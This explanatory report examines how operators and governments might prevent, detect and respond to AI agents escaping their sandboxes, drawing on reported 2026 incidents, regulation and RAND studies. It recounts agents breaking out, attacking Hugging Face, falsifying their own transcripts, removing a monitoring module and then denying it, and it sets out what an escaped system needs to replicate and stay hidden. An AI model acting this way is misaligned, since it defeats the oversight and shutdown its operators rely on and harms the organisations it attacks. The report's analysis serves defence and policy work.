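Stopping a run requires a working switch and somebody willing to use it. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September. The company has since built what it calls a Control Room, which it says prevents any further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researchers who set up a job forgot to include a shutdown.

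Deciding to shut down an agent now takes far longer than the 35-second shutdown itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have about an hour to act. An hour would have been short enough to interrupt the July attack on Hugging Face, but it might be too long for a faster agent.

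The new rule helps most when staff are unsure, because it makes uncertainty a reason to pause. In June, by contrast, the agents carried on after the alert. The rule also protects an employee who stops an expensive run over a false alarm, provided managers accept some false alarms in order to catch real ones.

Companies have also made larger pauses on their own authority. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models intended for release, and it stopped its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. These pauses were real sacrifices and show that a developer can stop, but OpenAI also chose when to resume. Outside an emergency, no American regulator has routine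 power to order an end to a training run because its sandbox is inadequate.

### Answering for a failure

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 in the first state lawsuit over the 2026 attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to pay for violations of the law. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both general laws much older than modern AI.

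Some of the facts behind the lawsuit are hardly in dispute, because OpenAI's own technical report describes the escape, the break-in and the warnings that staff had beforehand. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims.

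The state's figure of at least 80 incidents is also hard to interpret, because the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times but has not answered detailed questions about the cases. OpenAI denies being secretive. It points to its published reports and its notices to affected organisations, and argues that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

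Few binding rules directly cover testing or internal use. OpenAI (2026) names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act as the main laws behind its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework mostly concerns models the company has released, but it extends to internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

California's Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, and report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

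The Act's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a large gap. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer has to report a model's misconduct mainly if the model deceived the developer to defeat its controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it meets the rest of the definition.

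The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when most of the 2026 escapes happened. An accompanying code of practice also asks for assessments during development, but signing it is voluntary. Neither law requires a licence to begin a dangerous run or provides for routine inspection of the sandbox.

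### The American practices of October 2026

The most detailed official advice so far on such incidents came on October 16 from three American agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Their document uses the term "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The advice covers today's agents and does not assume a machine far above human ability.

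According to a summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, which may define the scope of the task or protect human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

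An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. By this test, Mythos Preview was instructed to break out, but not to publish the exploit. If a hostile web page tricks an agent into sending out passwords, the agencies treat that as an ordinary cyberattack, however much damage it does. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robotic arm without permission.

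The agencies group ten practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready | Give agents only the access they need; rehearse; assess the risk before a run |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary; keep agents away from logs |
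| Respond | Preserve and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity | Save weights and records; pause similar agents; cancel passwords they used |
| Recover | Strengthen containment and verify it before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Share timelines and transcripts with victims' response teams |

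A sensible lesson from 2026 is that operators should design their controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator that expects somebody to leave a connection open will also set up a way to notice the resulting traffic and cut it off. The practices go well beyond escape prevention, since the last three stages deal mainly with responding after an agent has done something it shouldn't.

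When AI is used to investigate an AI system, the agencies also want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check the analysis. The outside investigators at OpenAI lacked this check for much of their evidence, because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. For incidents during training, the agencies warn against recovery procedures that reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, a model that is penalised only when it writes down its plan to escape may learn to stop writing down its plans.

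The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that senior leadership should be satisfied with the risks before a run starts or resumes, and that organisations should work with independent external auditors. All of the guidance is voluntary, and both recommendations leave the final decision with the operator.

Its intended audience is also narrow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the NIST document addresses laboratories but not the organisations their agents attack, which also need advice. The author wants victims to keep their own logs of what each agent does with its credentials, because the agent can't rewrite those logs. Mitiga may benefit from this advice, but the July attack supports it, since agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

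### High-containment laboratories

Biologists have had institutions for dangerous work for much longer than AI developers have. Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, from the lowest for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill to the highest for pathogens such as Ebola. At the highest level, staff handle microbes inside sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Each level adds equipment and procedures, so researchers who study a harmless bacterium don't have to take the precautions required for Ebola.

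In the United States, a laboratory that wants to work with listed pathogens must also register with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run this system. Inspectors visit the building, the FBI checks the staff, and certain risky experiments need separate approval. Staff receive training every year. If a pathogen escapes its primary containment, goes missing or exposes a worker, the laboratory must notify the government immediately and follow up in writing within seven days.

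This system covers all four functions and involves someone outside the laboratory in each. It has gaps, because it applies only to listed pathogens and the general guidance on biosafety levels is not itself law. But a laboratory can't authorize itself to keep Ebola virus.

Laboratory accidents still happen regularly. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) counted 727 reports between 2004 and 2010, or about two a week. Eleven involved infected laboratory workers, none of whom died or passed the infection on. Most reports therefore describe a layer that failed without serious consequences. Having several layers is meant to keep such failures minor, and reporting is meant to record them.

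The worldwide record is worse. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2023) found reports of 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. These are minimum figures, because many laboratories don't have to publish their accidents. It is also impossible to calculate a rate per experiment, because nobody knows how many took place.

A 2007 escape in Britain shows how an institution can fail along with a physical barrier. Foot-and-mouth virus from a research site at Pirbright infected cattle on nearby farms, probably after leaking from old drains. The organisations responsible for the site had discussed replacing the pipes for years, but nobody had funded the work. The site was licensed and inspected, but no one with the authority to close it treated the known weakness as a reason to do so.

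The comparison with AI fails in several places. Biologists usually know which pathogen they will handle and can choose the containment level before they begin, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do during or after training. Astra already existed when OpenAI concluded on August 7 that it might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI had to move work into stricter environments while some of it was paused. A grading system for AI would need to set the level from a forecast of the model's abilities, with a margin in case the model proves more capable than expected, and test repeatedly during training.

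Inspection is also less reliable for AI sandboxes than for laboratories. An inspector can use smoke to check whether air flows into a laboratory, and the air won't behave differently because an inspector is present. Nobody has an equally simple test for a sandbox. An escape that a laboratory misses is also sometimes discovered because people fall ill, but two companies that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

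AI should be easier to supervise than dangerous pathogens in one respect, because fewer organisations are involved. More than 200 American organisations are registered to hold listed pathogens, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A small team of inspectors could visit all these companies often, if it could recruit people who understood the systems.

### Are institutions too slow?

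AI companies can change a model in days, while laws and standards often take years. OpenAI cancelled the successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra came out, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. At that pace, an assessor who spends four months on one model may report after the company has replaced it. The same post says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body, but not until early 2027. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

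Institutions also depend on what developers disclose. TechRadar reports that an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI reported an Australian breach to the authorities after 84 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A Reuters article carried by Hindustan Times adds that some breakouts became known only because independent researchers discovered them.

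The complaint about speed is stronger for some functions than for others. The developer, not a government office, has to stop an agent within 35 seconds, under rules settled beforehand. Regulators can take longer to approve a run, because it can't begin until they do. Slow approval would delay research, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one if regulators required approval only for the most dangerous runs. Rules can also be general enough that they don't need to change with each new model, such as a duty to prove that every route to the internet is closed.

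Mandatory reporting would address part of the disclosure problem. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to a designated authority. Developers currently do much more sharing than formal reporting. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, and its *Safety Systems* lists six initial reports under it, but the company wrote the rules and can change them. A legal duty to report incidents, including near-misses, would also let regulators spot a weakness in a shared product before it caused harm at a second laboratory.

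A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that they will be reported. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory that handled listed pathogens. The law required the university to tell the CDC, but it did not do so until a campaign group began asking for its records the following year. The CDC then suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine. The law worked eventually, but only because an outsider had another way to find out. Developers also can't report incidents they have missed, as Anthropic at first missed its January case.

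Audits can catch some of what reports leave out. Suppose a developer's records contain 50 serious incidents that it has not reported, and an auditor examines each record with a 5% chance. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A small random audit is therefore good at exposing a habit of concealment, but it has only a 5% chance of finding a single hidden incident. The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses the records and can recognise an incident in them. If the developer chooses which runs and employees the auditor sees, the 92% figure no longer applies. American legislators are debating a bill that would require independent security audits for the most powerful models, and its value would depend heavily on who chooses what the auditor sees.

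The auditor also needs to be independent of the government's own decisions. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that federally funded research centres do the assessment instead. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

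Liability gives a developer a reason to take care even when no one inspects its work. The October practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects courts and others to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. A company that ignored a published warning to test its shutdown system would find it harder to argue that a failed shutdown was unforeseeable. A lawsuit can also force disclosure, although California complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

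Penalties have to be large enough to change a developer's behaviour. If a violation carries a $1 million penalty and has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the expected cost is $100,000, far less than the cost of pausing a large training run. Damages could be much higher, but they come after the harm and can't exceed what the company can pay. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make a developer guard against a break-in at another company, but it adds little when a disaster would bankrupt the developer many times over. For that kind of risk, a regulator would have to be able to refuse permission beforehand.

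## What can be done after a system has escaped?

Rules and inspections make an escape less likely, but operators and governments also need a plan in case one happens. Their options depend on what escaped. In the 2026 incidents, the models stayed on hardware the developers controlled, so stopping the run stopped the agents. If a copy of a model's weights is running somewhere else, responders have to find it and cut off whatever it needs to keep running.

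### What an escaped system needs

To keep running on its own, an escaped system needs computing hardware, which it must either pay for or steal access to. It also needs a way to copy itself onto that hardware and enough concealment that the hardware's owner doesn't switch it off.

Finding hardware is a serious obstacle for the largest escaped models. A trillion-parameter model needs about a terabyte of fast memory, so it has to run on a group of data-centre processors. If eight of these rent for $3 an hour each, running one copy costs about $17,500 a month. A system that can't earn the money has to steal access to the processors, and somebody may eventually notice the bill or the missing capacity. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable.

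Copying a system also takes more than moving its weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks that test such skills separately, for example buying computing time from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the hardware and keep their access to it. The tasks are simpler than replication in real conditions, where models would have to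 complete several steps in a row without anybody noticing, and AISI thought models were unlikely to manage that.

The sequence matters because a system has to get through every stage to succeed. As a rough example, if it has a 60% chance of getting through each of four stages, its chance of getting through all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But if it can make 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 94%. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found a similar effect in an isolated test network, where single attacks by a self-copying AI program were unreliable, but its many copies kept trying until one worked.

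Repeated attempts make concealment harder. If each attempt has a 10% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one alert in 20 attempts is 88%. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff let the agents continue.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents running on AI companies' own computers could set up a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents that operate on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Companies could withdraw from the assessment without anyone announcing it, so a developer with embarrassing results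 could have quietly dropped out.

METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and developers have since built more capable models. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that agents could gain access to other people's hardware in real conditions, but that was a smaller task than installing a terabyte of weights and keeping them running unnoticed.

### Noticing an escape and confirming it

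*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery. For example, responders notice strange traffic, confirm that an AI system is causing it, stop the system from spreading, remove what is left of it, and restore the services that the emergency disrupted. The American practices of October 2026 follow a similar order.

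Gruetzemacher's paper focuses on the later steps and leaves detection and verification aside. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That is plausible once the damage has begun, but less reassuring if a system stays quiet while it spreads. OpenAI took twelve days to notice agents on its own network, and a developer's monitors can't see a copy on someone else's server.

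*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found serious gaps in these early steps. Experts had not agreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer may not be able to monitor it. Companies' safety frameworks also set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

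The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers rehearse how they would raise the alarm. It also recommends that governments track large computing resources, which would help investigators look for an escaped copy of a large model. The American agencies have since defined a control incident, though only in voluntary guidance. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

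### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is useless when regaining control is impossible, so for those cases he looks for preparations that would have kept control possible. For the costly cases, he asks whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

In an accidental case, no system is trying to defeat its operators. For example, trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow and drain a market of money. Disconnecting them from one another ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and the reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down when its pumps stopped. A circuit-breaker acts without human approval and is easy to reset. It should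 also fail safe, so that the system disconnects if the breaker stops working.

An adversarial system works against the people responding to it and adapts to what they do. For such a system, Gruetzemacher recommends graduated escalation, which he borrows from nuclear strategy. Officials would authorise increasingly severe measures one step at a time and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

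He sorts both kinds of response into three classes, according to how far they disrupt infrastructure.

| Class | Disruption | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches; sandboxes; compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; sending other AI systems against the rogue one |
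| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing national networks; emergency control of computing power | Shutting down networks; denying computing power; coordinated international action |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse |

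The measures target five kinds of infrastructure that a system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much a shutdown would harm people. He proposes that officials move to a higher class when the incident is doing about as much damage as the response would. This works for an incident that causes visible damage as it grows, but if a system spreads quietly first, officials who wait for damage to appear would miss the period when a less harmful response could still work.

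Circuit-breakers are a poor fit for Class 2, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, because a false alarm would be disastrous. Suppose a breaker checks conditions every hour and has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. That risk is tolerable for a breaker that pauses one data centre, but not for one that cuts off a country's electricity.

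Responders may also be unable to tell an accident from an attack, and the framework doesn't explain how to. OpenAI's July incident had features of both. Taking the package service offline interrupted the agents, as a circuit-breaker would, but soon after the tests resumed, one of them found another way out, as an adversary might. If responders are unsure and can tolerate the disruption, it is safer to treat the incident as an attack and keep the measures in place until somebody has checked.

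### Stand-down drills

The mildest responses depend on agents stopping when their operator tells them to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends testing this with a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any systems. The article argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey the order.

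An agent may stop working while its passwords remain valid, or lose its passwords while a program it started keeps running. The software harness around the model controls what the agent can do, so operators should use it to cut off access whether or not the model cooperates. They should also inspect accounts, connections and running programs rather than rely on the agent's assurance that it has stopped, because such assurances can be false. In October, one of OpenAI's agents removed its own monitoring module and then denied having done so.

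A shutdown drill has to include all the agents that work together. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 99.9% chance of stopping, the chance that they all stop is only about 30%. Agents that can communicate might also pass unfinished work to one that is still running, and testing one agent at a time would miss this.

A model that recognises a drill might obey during it and disobey in a real emergency. A drill is therefore better evidence that the operator can remove the model's access than that the model will obey. Drills also test only agents within the operator's reach, not copies on somebody else's hardware.

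### Why removal has to come before reopening

Containment stops a system from operating freely but may leave copies behind. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders reconnect the networks while copies remain, the threat may return at nearly its original size.

Suppose an escaped system doubles its number of copies every day, and responders then freeze the network and have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy.

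| Days before the freeze | Copies | Expected number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.3 | 72% |
| 8 | 256 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 | practically zero |

If even one copy survives and responders reopen the network, it can grow back to 4,096 copies in another twelve days. A shortage of suitable hardware would slow a real system down, but a single surviving copy could still replace the ones that were removed.

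An adversarial system could be even harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides dormant pieces of itself on many people's devices and restarts when the news suggests that restrictions are easing. This would be difficult to do, because the system would need access to many devices and might run very slowly. A system still running in confinement could also try to deceive or persuade the people removing it.

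Responders can restart machines in a limited "safe mode" and examine them before restoring normal service. They can replace hardware they don't trust, or restore electricity while leaving networks disconnected. Gruetzemacher considers permanent restrictions the surest method but doubts that governments would accept them, because a surviving system would probably stay quiet and the temptation to reconnect would be strong.

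The harm caused by the restrictions themselves would create the pressure to reconnect. Supply chains depend on digital networks, and Gruetzemacher expects that an interruption of several days could cause severe shortages. A long power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment. He adds that recovery should preserve working government and people's freedom to change course later. A quick restoration that left a few people with emergency powers would not meet that standard.

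### Three options with global reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous system had already spread around the world. It considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised software.

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover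 a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions.

The pulse might do more damage to power grids than to the computers it was meant to destroy. People would then lose electricity and communications while a system with shielded machines or backups kept running. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know which data centres to target, they can cut power to those sites instead.

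Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The American government would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Website names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer thinks this might be the more tractable target. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
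- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, however, and private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment. They would slow the rogue system without removing it, and the people hunting it would have to coordinate without the internet.

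The specialised software would itself spread from machine to machine. One version, "digital vermin", would use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer rates these as more likely to work and less destructive than the other options, but they remain highly speculative. A hunter/killer under tight human control may be too constrained to win, but giving it enough freedom to win may turn it into a second rogue system. The hunter/killer would have an important advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power.

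Gruetzemacher would save such software for the removal stage, because a shutdown can cut off a system's hardware or networks more quickly. Vermeer suggests combining several methods, but doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should coordinate in advance, and that preventing such a crisis is essential.

Vermeer's results are pessimistic partly because he excluded local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which he considers likely to be critical to an overall strategy. The study is good evidence that no government should count on improvising a worldwide response, but it provides little evidence about a prepared local one. Gruetzemacher was one of the study's peer reviewers and builds on Vermeer's work, so their agreement about the need for preparation should not count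 as two independent findings.

### What officials could not settle

RAND also tested how people might make such decisions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. The scenario began after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. When it moved forward a week, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

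In the first part, participants could not establish who had attacked, and the right response depended on who it was. They thought an attack by China would call for military preparations around Taiwan, whereas one by a rogue AI system would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. Participants eventually learned from the scenario who had attacked, but real officials might have to act without knowing. Even in the July case, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed four days after the public announcement to connect their investigations.

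Participants also did not know which machines to shut down, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could organise a selective shutdown. Private companies own most of the relevant systems, and some of the robots come from abroad. Nobody could estimate the social and economic side effects of the emergency measures. In two of the exercises, participants also asked how the public would react. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to understand the agents' goals, but the agents did not communicate.

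Regardless of who was responsible, participants favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. For the future, they wanted faster analysis of AI systems, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

The exercise can't show how well a real government would perform. According to the report, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and the designers had chosen a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at that point, which partly reflects the scenario. The questions they couldn't answer are more informative, because governments could work on most of them now. For example, a government could list the machines it might have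 to switch off without knowing a future AI system's goals.

### How tractable is resilience?

Gruetzemacher calls resilience "a particularly tractable lever" for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He uses the term to mean both keeping it physically possible to regain control and helping society survive the measures needed to regain it.

To keep control possible, he suggests that autonomous robots should stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission. The hardware would enforce this, so software could not override it. Large power stations would have a manual shutdown that no network command could block, and two people would have to authenticate in person to restart them. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that would bind even a superintelligence. He also favours monitoring the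 equipment that people could use to engineer dangerous pathogens, to make it harder for a rogue system to obtain biological weapons.

To make emergency shutdowns survivable, governments would prepare supplies of food, medicine and electricity. This would also make officials more willing to order a shutdown. Suppose they believe that a dangerous system is loose with probability p. A shutdown would cost C, and would prevent a fraction e of an expected loss L. On expected cost alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if

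p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

If the shutdown costs $200 billion and would prevent half of a $2 trillion loss, officials should order it once they are more than 20% sure that a system has escaped. If better preparation halves the cost of the shutdown, the threshold falls to 10%. Preparation can therefore partly compensate for weak verification, because officials don't need to be as certain before they act.

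Resilience can't replace detection. A robot that needs regular permission to operate will keep getting it until somebody has a reason to withhold it, and a manual switch does nothing until someone decides to use it. Food reserves are different because they would help in any disaster that interrupts supplies, including a storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack. These other benefits are probably the strongest argument that resilience is politically feasible, since people can support it without agreeing about AI.

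Building resilience also doesn't require solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, or pausing AI development. That makes it easier to start, but finishing would be expensive and slow. A month of basic food for 340 million people would cost about $20 billion at $2 per person per day, before storage and transport. Redesigning robots and power stations would take years. Researchers have long studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. He also doesn't know which organisation could manage the work needed to keep control possible.

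Some kinds of resilience would also help the escaped system. Backup power can keep a hospital open during a blackout, but it can also keep a data centre running. The internet's many alternative routes help keep it working in a storm, and they are the main reason Vermeer thinks nobody could fully disconnect it. Planners would have to protect essential services while making sure people can still switch off the machines a rogue system might run on.

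Gruetzemacher hopes good preparation would deter an AI system from trying to take control. Deterrence could work only if the system weighs its chances of success and believes people would carry out the shutdown. It would not prevent an accident. He notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might take significant risks anyway.

Many of these measures also depend on other countries adopting them. If one country requires its robots to stop when they lack human permission to continue, and another exports robots that don't stop, an escaped system can use the exported ones.

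## Which approach is more tractable?

A problem is tractable if the people working on it can expect to make progress. Escape prevention is one part of containment. Developers and governments have limited money and staff, so they have to decide whether to spend more on preventing escape or on the other parts, which are checking what a system sends out, protecting what an escaped system could damage, and preparing to respond to an escape.

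### The case for concentrating on the boundary

Escape prevention has a clear test of success. Engineers can tell an agent to reach the internet from inside a sandbox and see whether it does. If it succeeds, they know what to fix and can repeat the attack to check the repair. Nobody can run a comparable test of how a country would cope with an escaped system.

The engineering is also well established. Sandboxes, virtual machines and network filters protected ordinary computers long before anyone needed them for AI agents, and several failures in 2026 had simple causes, such as an open connection or a misconfigured DNS service. A developer can fix these on its own hardware without asking permission. Broad containment requires cooperation from many more people. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require developers, companies that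 host models, companies that build services on them, and users to secure the systems they control. Any of these groups may be slow to act.

Finally, an escape may be irreversible. Stopping an agent inside its sandbox ends only a test run, but a developer that loses a copy of its model's weights may never get every copy back. Even a successful response to an escape usually begins after some damage has been done.

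However, a clear test can measure the wrong thing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that AI companies increasingly use models to write code for their successors and to monitor them. A model could falsify experimental results or mislead researchers without leaving the machines it has permission to use. The developer would count no escapes, but the next model might be less safe than anyone realised.

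Someone who favours the boundary can reply that no single strategy has to cover everything. Even an imperfect boundary stops many escapes with little effort, and a model that sabotages research has fewer ways to turn the sabotage into a disaster if it can't reach the outside world. That is a good reason to build the boundary first, but other methods are still needed to deal with the sabotage itself.

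### The case for broad containment

Broad containment can work with an imperfect boundary, because operators prepare for an escape and may have time to respond. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, its newer monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what the monitors needed to find, but 30 hours is enough time to switch off many machines by hand.

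The wider approach also covers the aftermath of an escape, and harmful answers and designs that a system has permission to send out. Parts of it work against systems the developer has never controlled, such as another company's agents.

The main weakness of containment is that nobody can say when enough has been done. A government can always protect one more waterworks. A developer might also excuse a poor sandbox by pointing to an untested response plan, and a system able to escape the sandbox may also be able to defeat the response.

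Operators can partly fix this vagueness by dividing the work into tasks with definite results. "Every agent stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order" is easy to check, unlike "we can contain our models." Operators can also test whether cancelled passwords stop working and whether backups restore properly. These tests don't show whether a system that gets past the boundary would also get past the response, and the value of spending on both depends heavily on whether it would.

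### What each improvement buys

Suppose a developer makes N runs, an agent escapes in a fraction p of them, and the response stops a fraction r of the escapes before they exceed the chosen bound. The expected number of uncontained escapes is

U = N × p × (1 − r).

With 100,000 runs, an average of one escape per 100,000 runs, and a response that contains half of escapes, the expected number of uncontained escapes (U) is 0.5. The developer could lower U by improving the boundary, the response or both.

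| Arrangement | Expected escapes | Response fails in | Expected uncontained escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Boundary ten times better | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Response works 90% of the time | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Both improvements | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Both, but systems that beat the better boundary also defeat the response | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |

These figures are invented. The better boundary reduces U more than the better response does only because the boundary's failure rate falls by a factor of ten and the response's by a factor of five. Halving either rate halves U, so the developer should work on whichever rate it can halve more easily.

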